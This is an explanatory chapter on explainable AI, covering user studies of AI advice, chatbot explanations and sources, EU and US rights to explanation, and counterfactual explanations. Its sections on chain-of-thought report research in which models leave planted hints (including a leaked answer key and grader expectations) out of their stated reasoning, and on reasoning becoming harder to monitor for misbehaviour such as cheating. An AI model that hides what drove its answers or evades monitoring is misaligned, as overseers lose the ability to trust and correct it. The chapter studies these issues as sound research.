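People seemed to avoid the visible formula's drawbacks when they priced the apartments before seeing the model's estimate. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested deciding first and two other forms of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting quick judgments so that people think a decision through. In the study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a good low-carbohydrate replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of meals. It explained each replacement it suggested by stating how much carbohydrate the swap would save and how similar it would taste.

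Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, participants had to choose first, click a button to ask for the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table gives results for picking the right ingredient.

| Version | Right, all meals (%) | Right when the AI was wrong (%) | Followed the AI when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | 49 | – |
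| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56 | 8 | 64 |
| Cognitive forcing | 57 | 27 | 48 |

When the AI was wrong, people who were forced to think succeeded more than three times as often as other AI users, but still much less often than people who had no AI. Over all meals, forcing people to think made no significant difference. The three forcing methods didn't differ significantly, so the improvement isn't specific to choosing first. Every version with an AI also included an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of explanations from that of the advice.

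People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that picks its display by user ratings could pick one that encourages over-reliance. Cognitive forcing also helped some people more than others. When Buçinca and colleagues counted an answer as right only if both the ingredient and its replacement were the best choices, forcing raised the share of right answers on wrong advice from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoy demanding thought. Among the others, the rise from 3 to 6 per cent was not statistically significant.

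### Checking a path through a maze

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check advice by weighing the effort against the benefit. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

chance that the advice is wrong × value of a right answer > cost of checking

In many earlier experiments, the explanation didn't make the AI's answer easier to check. Reading an AI's argument about a passage, for example, can take as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question yourself.

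They tested this account with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In a study of 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 × 50. It also made people more accurate in the largest mazes, though the researchers had not planned that analysis.

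Further studies varied the other parts of the inequality. When the researchers wrote the path as a list of directions, which is tedious to follow, people over-relied about as much as with no explanation. When the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version. Another 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer, and over-relied less when the bonus was higher. If one suggestion in five is wrong, a thorough check is worth an average of 0.2 cents with the small bonus and 10 cents with the large one.

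These results support one argument for working on the interface, which is that an explanation helps when it makes the output easier to verify. They also suggest why the apartment formula didn't help. It shows exactly how the model reached $1,516,000, but users still have to judge whether the apartment would sell for that much, which the warning about bathrooms made easier.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case, because a path that crosses no walls proves that the exit is right. Nothing similar can prove an apartment's price or the risk that a borrower will default, so a display can only partly reduce the work of checking those predictions. The researchers also made sure every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong path, but a real system could give a wrong answer with an explanation that looks sound.

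### Hundreds of experiments together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of individual scores. People with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combining them brought gains when people were better than the AI, and losses when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave explanations did not account for the differences between experiments.

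In a newer analysis covering generative AI, *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) had AI agents find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The gains over people alone were larger in experiments with explanations. This could mean that people understood the advice better, or only that they followed a superior AI more often. The analysis can't show which, because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

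*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful reading of the 2024 data. In most of the experiments, participants got no feedback on whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. With explanations but no feedback, people and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both, g was +0.30, but this estimate comes from 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments randomly varied whether people got feedback.

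Participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment learned after every review whether they had been right. Working with the model, they outperformed both people alone and the model alone. But they did just as well when they saw only the model's confidence, so the explanations may not have caused the improvement.

### Useful without being faithful

The highlighted path fits Jacovi and Goldberg's point that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. It would help just as much if the AI had picked its exit by some other method and a separate program had drawn the path afterwards. The apartment formula is faithful, since it is exactly what the model computes, but seeing it didn't make people's estimates more accurate. Moshkovitz and colleagues give a similar medical example, in which a heat map correctly highlights a lesion that the radiologist has already found but doesn't help her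 decide what to do about it.

They accept that an explanation may not need to be faithful if the user only wants to know whether to rely on one output. An auditor checking a bank's model for hidden use of postcodes still needs a faithful explanation. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have qualified experts test predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes than explain opaque models to users after the fact. Such testing can establish how often a model is right, but not why it refused a particular applicant.

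### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Moshkovitz and colleagues counted 617 papers, of which 77 per cent proposed a new method and 11 per cent included a user study. A language model classified the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' on 88 per cent of a sample of 25. User studies were more common, at 19 to 20 per cent, among papers on explanation at two 2025 conferences on computer vision and language processing. They are also more common at conferences on human–computer interaction, which the count left out.

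The 34 researchers and practitioners in the team's survey described a recent project in which they had used post hoc explanations. They could choose several answers to most questions.

| Question | Answers (% of respondents) |
|---|---|
| What was the explanation for? | Finding patterns in data 58.8; building trust 58.8; debugging 52.9; complying with regulations 8.8 |
| Why this method? | Easy to use or well documented 52.9; popular 47.1; backed by rigorous research 29.4 |
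| How did you check that it was correct? | Expert knowledge 44.1; sanity checks 38.2; a quantitative measure 35.3; a user study 11.8 |
| What was difficult? | Checking its quality 44.1; understanding it or explaining it to end users 44.1; fitting it into existing work 38.2 |
| Did it help? | Significantly 44.1; moderately 32.4 |

About three-quarters of the 34 respondents thought the explanations had helped at least moderately, but only four had run a user study. The sample is small and mostly academic, and people who like explanations may have been more likely to respond. Of nine other respondents who had used only readable models, seven said the model had helped significantly and three had tested it with users.

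## Showing sources and reasoning beside a chatbot's answer

A chatbot answers in prose and usually justifies its answer, whereas a model that estimates apartment prices returns only a price. If someone asks whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the chatbot might answer no, compare the two populations and link to an almanac. Some products also show reasoning that the model wrote before answering.

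### How a chatbot produces each part

A chatbot generates its justification the same way it generates its answer, one token at a time. If the answer comes first, the justification can't have influenced it, though the justification may still be true and useful. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, distinguish explaining why an answer is correct from explaining why the model gave it. To prepare an experiment, they asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of twelve questions was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It produced a supporting paragraph every time, and only three of the twelve paragraphs for wrong answers contradicted themselves.

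Asking a chatbot how it reached its answer only produces more text, which may not match how it computed the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers gave the method taught in school, but its network had used a different one.

Links usually come from a program that searches for the question and adds passages from the pages it finds to the model's prompt. A reader can follow a link to check whether the page supports the claim. The link doesn't show that the model relied on the page, since the model might have given the same answer without it. Some sources are also unreliable. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of popular AI search engines that found frequent inaccurate sources and unsupported statements, and a medical case study in which ChatGPT invented sources.

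A phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" is generated text too. It may not match the probability that the network assigns to its answer, and users normally can't see that probability.

Chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its final answer. It can affect the answer, unlike a justification written afterward, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. But the network's layers may already have determined the answer, so that the reasoning makes no difference. Something in the prompt may also change the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

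### Right and wrong answers from a fictional chatbot

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each while thinking aloud. Participants agreed with ChatGPT's first response in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong, and they were slightly more confident when it was wrong. One question was how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if each square holds twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until checking the sources.

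For the main experiment, the researchers registered their design and analysis before collecting data. They recruited 308 adults in the United States, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The questions were hard enough that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered each one correctly. Theta got four of the eight right, but participants didn't know this and got no feedback. Its answers came with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without three links. Each person saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the internet themselves.

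In each cell below, the first figure is for right answers and the second for wrong ones.

| Outcome | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot (%) | 67.2 / 78.2 | 78.2 / 82.8 | 73.4 / 68.2 | 79.9 / 76.9 |
| Confidence in own answer (1–7) | 4.55 / 4.92 | 5.26 / 5.47 | 5.50 / 5.43 | 5.83 / 5.61 |
| Quality of the justification (1–7) | 2.58 / 2.81 | 5.52 / 5.51 | 4.45 / 3.90 | 5.99 / 5.44 |
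| Help in deciding (1–7) | 2.56 / 2.91 | 5.14 / 5.32 | 4.90 / 4.59 | 6.13 / 5.62 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up (%) | 71.4 / 65.3 | 28.2 / 27.6 | 34.4 / 47.1 | 12.7 / 25.6 |
| Time (minutes) | 1.05 / 0.89 | 1.08 / 1.05 | 1.24 / 1.39 | 1.30 / 1.44 |

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by almost 5. Without sources, participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers equally highly. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The 6-point rise was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two changes was. Sources therefore helped people a little in telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who always agreed with Theta would have been right 50 per cent of the time. On average across right and wrong answers, participants were right 44.5 per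 cent of the time with the answer only, 47.7 with an explanation, 52.6 with sources and 51.5 with both.

Kim and colleagues point out that real chatbots are right much more often than Theta. If people responded to a more accurate chatbot as they did to Theta, showing an explanation with the sources would produce more right answers than showing sources alone once the chatbot was right more than about 57 per cent of the time. But users would catch only 23 per cent of its errors, compared with 32 per cent with sources alone. A designer who cares most about rare, serious mistakes might still leave the explanation out.

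Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link and 45 clicked in all four tasks that offered links. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37.0 per cent of the questions right, compared with 24.2 per cent for people who had links but didn't click. More careful people may click more, so the links may not have caused the whole difference. Nearly two-thirds of the people who clicked still gave the wrong answer, even though the researchers had checked that the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some participants used the links as a sign of quality without reading them. In the final questionnaire, 29 people wrote that they had rejected answers for lacking sources.

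Three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, and only three questions had them, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions.

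### Length and expressed confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence by taking the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D and rescaling them to add up to one. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its earlier answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". In their illustration, the model gives its answer a 46 per cent probability of being right, while a person who reads its explanation puts the probability at 95 per cent.

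The researchers measured a calibration gap, which concerns whether stated confidence matches how often answers are right, and a discrimination gap, which concerns whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For example, a person who is 60 per cent confident in every answer, when 60 per cent of them are right, is well calibrated but can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

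In one experiment, 122 people read language models' ordinary explanations and overestimated how often the models were right. In a second, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording reflected the model's own confidence, people judged its accuracy more realistically and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

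The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are now old. The researchers also chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so only 50 to 63 per cent of the answers were right, which left plenty of room for overestimation. Still, the second experiment shows that a number from inside the network can improve what the user reads. That number estimates whether the answer is right but does not explain why the model chose it.

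An earlier fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), also found overconfidence. People who saw explanations or retrieved passages reported an average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, in their wrong judgments.

### Planting a hint

In Kim and colleagues' first study, nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's responses were somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. The step-by-step layout of its mathematics persuaded some of them. Three others, all knowledgeable about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

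Researchers can test this for chain of thought by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a method from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. The model first answers a multiple-choice question by itself, and suppose it picks B. The researcher then asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, which is wrong. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change. A faithful chain of thought should then mention the professor. If it only gives chemical reasons for choosing C, it has left out the influence that mattered. The score is

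faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

According to Young, Chen and colleagues measured faithfulness rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. They also found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. If users trust longer reasoning more, as they did longer explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' study, they may trust unfaithful reasoning more.

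Young tested twelve models with public weights on 498 questions. Besides the professor's opinion, the hints included a false claim that the model had chosen C before, tags that appeared to contain the answer key, a remark about what the automatic grader expected, and an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure searched for telltale words and passed unclear cases to three other models.

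| Model | Word search and three judges (%) | Claude as judge (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 | 7.7 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0 | 75.3 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 | 20.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 | 9.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2 | 73.1 | 18.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2 | 56.9 | 23.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1 | 62.8 | 12.3 |
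| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 | −9.1 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4 | 60.9 | 6.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 | 10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 | −2.6 |

The rates depend heavily on the method. Qwen3.5-27B is almost perfectly faithful by one method, but by the other it leaves out nearly a third of the hints. The word search counts any mention of the professor, while the Claude judge checks whether the reasoning presents the hint as a cause of the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in 2025 and 75 per cent in Young's study, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a looser judge and possible updates to the model. Model size explained very little of the difference between models.

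With Claude as judge, models acknowledged the unauthorised answer in 79.4 per cent of cases, the professor in 53.9 per cent and their own supposed earlier choice in 35.5 per cent. Part of this difference may come from Young counting every switch to the suggested answer as caused by the hint, even if the model would have switched anyway. If that happened in 2 per cent of runs, or about 120 times for each hint, those cases would make up 18 per cent of the 650 switches after the earlier-choice hint, but only 4 per cent of the 3,232 after the unauthorised answer.

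Which text a chatbot displays matters a great deal to its user. By a rough word count, 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. A more ordinary explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one option, and there is little reason for a short reply to that request to mention a hint.

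The test also covers only influences that a researcher thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithfulness without planting hints, for example by asking logically opposite questions and checking whether a model argues for the same answer to both. Models that write long reasoning were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

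### Does the answer need the reasoning?

Even reasoning that mentions every influence may not be what produced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the missing or altered steps. Replacing the reasoning with rows of full stops didn't improve accuracy, so the extra computation from more tokens can't be the only reason that reasoning helps. Reasoning was often more faithful in smaller models than in larger ones, and it was less faithful on easier addition problems.

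Those findings suggest that a model's written reasoning is most informative when the model can't solve the problem without writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites later work that suggests the same, and evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A user who reads such text sees an orderly argument but can't tell which steps affected the answer.

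Newer models need to write less. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied this at OpenAI. They measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning, and how well models can control what their reasoning contains. The first ability improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

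perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ )

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4. Developers try to lower perplexity because it makes models more capable, so they also weaken the need for visible reasoning without intending to. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase control over the reasoning.

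Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect, but conclude that chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models improve. A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draws the same conclusion and asks all leading developers to publish how this usefulness changes as their own models improve. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

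None of these results measures how often reasoning text is faithful overall, and incomplete reasoning text can still be useful. A model might omit the professor's hint but still write that it plans to cheat on a test. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading chains of thought can catch misbehaviour far better than looking only at actions and outputs. But OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the forum post *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

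Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the output. They use mutual information:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

H is uncertainty, measured in bits. Suppose a reader thinks the model is equally likely to say yes or no, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and has 0.2 bits left after reading the reasoning. The reasoning then carries 0.8 bits of information about the output. This training made monitoring easier in three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways. However, text can predict an answer without describing how the network found it, so a chain of thought containing only "I will say no" would score very well.

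### A dashboard for what the chatbot infers about its user

An interface can also display information from the network's activations. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the activations of a prominent open-source language model contained information about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Their dashboard shows these inferences beside the conversation as it goes on and lets the user change them.

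The tool for reading such information is a probe, a small model that predicts a property from a network's activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe. A researcher collects conversations with users whose education is known, records the activation vector h for each, and fits a vector of weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

comes close to 1 for users with a degree and 0 for the others. The network itself doesn't change. In an invented example with two-number vectors, w is (1.5, −1), b is −0.5, and a conversation produces h = (2, 1). Then w·h + b is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probe gives an 82 per cent chance that the user has a degree.

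Researchers can use the same weights to change the inference. Subtracting w from h gives (0.5, 2), which lowers the probe's estimate to 15 per cent. The arithmetic guarantees this fall whether or not the chatbot uses the information, so researchers need to test whether the chatbot then writes a different answer. They should also push h equally far in a random direction, to check that this changes the answer less.

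Chen, Wu and colleagues report that people appreciated seeing the internal states, which helped them expose biased behaviour and made them feel more in control. Feeling in control is weaker evidence than making better decisions, and Buçinca and colleagues found that people who liked a system tended to do worse when it was wrong. The help in exposing bias is stronger evidence. Suppose a user asks how to get to a conference, and the chatbot suggests a coach. The user changes the inferred status from low to high and asks again, and the chatbot suggests a flight. The user has learned that the inferred status affected the suggestion, which a written justification would not have revealed.

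The labels may still mislead. Users with degrees may write longer sentences, so a probe for education could partly detect sentence length. Changing "education" would then also change how the chatbot responds to long sentences. A leaky concept score has a similar problem, because it carries information beyond the concept it is named for.

For the question about Brazil, a user who opens a link to population figures can easily check whether the answer is true, as with the highlighted path through the maze. It is much harder to learn from the screen why the chatbot said no. The justification may have come after the decision, and the reasoning shown may omit what caused it. The dashboard can show whether the answer depends on one of four traits, but not what else influenced it or how the network got from the question to "No".

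## A refused phone contract: what the person affected must be told

People turned down by an automated system usually can't ignore its answer the way a chatbot user can, and they may never see the system. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. She asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute over the answer led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

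The case concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. When a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Dun & Bradstreet told the woman, whom the judgment calls CK, that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The City of Vienna declined to enforce that ruling because it thought the company had already complied, so CK challenged that decision in a Vienna court.

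The Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose, and the expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation. These items would suit a score calculated from a table of points, so the score may have been simple enough to understand, and the obstacle may have been secrecy rather than complexity.

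### The procedure actually applied

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. The Court reasoned that people need to know the reasons for an automated decision to properly exercise their right under the GDPR to contest it. A company has this duty to explain even if its system is complex.

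Sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A formula can't replace the explanation, though the Court didn't forbid companies to disclose formulas.

The word "actually" makes faithfulness part of the legal test. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but that account apparently didn't match the assessment the operator had used. If the Vienna court confirmed the mismatch, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how the real result came about. The Vienna court still had to decide the case itself, because the Court of Justice only interprets EU law (see its press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

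Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when this would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company must give the information it considers secret to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores the expert wanted for comparison. CK might therefore never see the formula, but a judge could compare it with what the company had told her.

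### The smallest change that reverses a refusal

The Court suggested one form of explanation that might suffice: telling CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This resembles the counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 with the GDPR in mind. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. To find it, a program searches for the altered input x′ that minimises

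λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, x the applicant's real data, y′ the output she needs, and d the distance between the real and altered data. The program raises λ until the model's output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggested measuring distance as

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much variable k differs between people. Dividing by it puts euros and missed payments on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences also favours changing only a few variables, which keeps the explanation short.

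Take a bank that refuses anyone with a default risk above 40 per cent, and suppose it uses this invented formula:

risk (%) = 10 + 5 × missed payments + debt in thousands of euros

An applicant with four missed payments and €20,000 of debt has a risk of 10 + 20 + 20 = 50 per cent. The median absolute deviation is one missed payment and €8,000 of debt. Each of these changes would bring her to exactly 40 per cent:

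| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| €10,000 less debt | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| One fewer missed payment and €5,000 less debt | 1 + 5/8 = 1.63 |
| Two fewer missed payments | 2/1 = 2.00 |

The bank would tell her that she would have got the loan with €10,000 less debt. With λ at 0.1, the program would stop too early, at a debt of €10,625 and a risk of 40.6 per cent. With λ at 10, it would come within about €6 of the right figure.

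The statement is true of the model, because the program ran the model on the altered data. The program doesn't need to examine the model's internal computation, so the method also works for opaque networks and lets the bank keep its formula secret. But the statement describes only a small part of how the model decides. If the model also used postcodes, the same applicant might have got the loan at an address two streets away. A bank that reported only the change in debt would hide this from her without telling her anything false.

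### Impossible changes and retrained models

The table lists three ways to reach 40 per cent, and other combinations would work too. The choice of scale determines which change is smallest. If the median absolute deviation for debt were €4,000, the distance for repaying €10,000 would double to 2.5, and "two fewer missed payments" would become the smallest change.

The applicant can't undo missed payments, so a program can avoid useless advice by holding the past fixed and changing only what she can influence. But to contest the decision, she might need to know whether fewer missed payments would have changed it. If two of the four payments were recorded as missed by mistake, learning that she would have been accepted with only two missed payments shows her that the error led to the refusal, which advice about debt wouldn't reveal.

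Changes can also have side effects that the search doesn't account for. For example, she might move to a better-paid job to repay the debt, which could raise her predicted risk if the model uses time in the current job.

Even advice she can follow may stop working if the bank changes its model. Suppose she spends a year repaying €10,000. Meanwhile, the bank retrains its model after a bad year for defaults, and the constant in the formula rises from 10 to 15. Her risk is now 15 + 20 + 10 = 45 per cent, and the bank refuses her again. The bank could have left a margin by advising her to reduce the debt to €5,000, but she would then have had to repay €5,000 more than the old model required. Or it could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period. The explanation itself contains no such promise, and the Court's suggestion concerns only what would have changed the past decision.

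### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

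Unlike the GDPR right, the right in Article 86 of the AI Act can also apply when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for an Austrian ministry, notes that Annex III includes credit scoring, but that Article 86 doesn't specify what information people must receive. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

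Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted that summer, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but not Article 86. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules for classifying systems as high-risk among those postponed, so it is unclear how people can use Article 86 before December 2027.

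The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Read literally, the exemption means a private bank that keeps its existing credit model unchanged may never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR right doesn't depend on any of these dates.

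A dispute involving another phone company has already brought Article 86 before the Court of Justice. A court in Sofia referred the case in November 2024 (Official Journal, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025). Its questions included whether a consumer can demand an explanation or the algorithm, and whether a judge can require the source code (Covington, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025). In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) wrote in May that the case was still pending and argued that it could not yet succeed under Article 86.

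The consumer organisation BEUC wants the Court's reading of the GDPR to carry over to Article 86. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) also calls for guidelines under which companies would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. This is a campaigning position, and the Court has not adopted it.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

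US law has a narrower rule that applies whether a person or a computer makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, usually in an adverse action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders using AI can't rely on that checklist when its reasons don't accurately and specifically describe the real ones. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023) gives the example of "purchasing history", which is too vague unless the lender adds details such as the type of shop or the goods bought.

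On 12 May 2025 the Bureau withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which applied the duty to complex algorithms, and its page for the 2023 circular is now labelled "archived". These circulars were policy statements. Withdrawing one doesn't repeal the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific reasons.

The main reason for a refusal can differ from the easiest way to reverse it. One way to choose the reasons is to compare the applicant with the average applicant, who in this example has one missed payment and €12,000 of debt. Her three extra missed payments add 15 points to her risk, and her extra €8,000 of debt adds 8. SHAP gives the same figures for a formula that adds its terms. The notice would therefore list missed payments first, while the counterfactual explanation gives lower debt as the way to reverse the refusal. Both are faithful to the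 model, but the notice is more useful if she wants to check her payment record, and the counterfactual if she wants to apply again.

### A scorecard, a notice or a trace

With a readable scorecard, Dun & Bradstreet could easily establish what it had actually applied to CK's data, and work out reasons and counterfactuals by hand. The Court rejected a *complex* formula, so a five-line table in plain language might satisfy the Court almost unchanged. A scorecard with hundreds of lines would need a summary, as the 4,000-term readmission model did.

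A well-designed notice could tell CK which data the company used, which mattered most and what would have changed the result. She would need this whatever kind of model produced the score. But the notice has to be based on the model that made the decision. The notice's design can't guarantee that, so somebody with access to the model has to check it.

If the score came from a neural network, a trace of its internal computation would be a poor explanation to send CK, since the Court ruled out a detailed account of every step. The trace could be more useful to a regulator or judge who wants to know whether the network relied on something the notice left out. A partial trace could reveal such a factor, but it couldn't show that there were no others.

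None of these laws prescribes a type of model. The EU judgment requires a faithful and intelligible explanation, and the US rule requires specific, accurate reasons. These requirements give companies some incentive to choose readable models, because a company that can't work out why its network refused somebody still owes that person an explanation. But a company could follow the Court's suggestion about different data by using an opaque model with a good counterfactual program. Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists would go further than either the EU or the US requirement.

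A readable model does not satisfy the law by itself. Dun & Bradstreet may well have had a simple table of points, but it still lost in 2019 because it had not told CK enough for her to understand her score.

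## Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing part of a language model's computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to graph the steps between a prompt and the next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

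### Storing three features in two numbers

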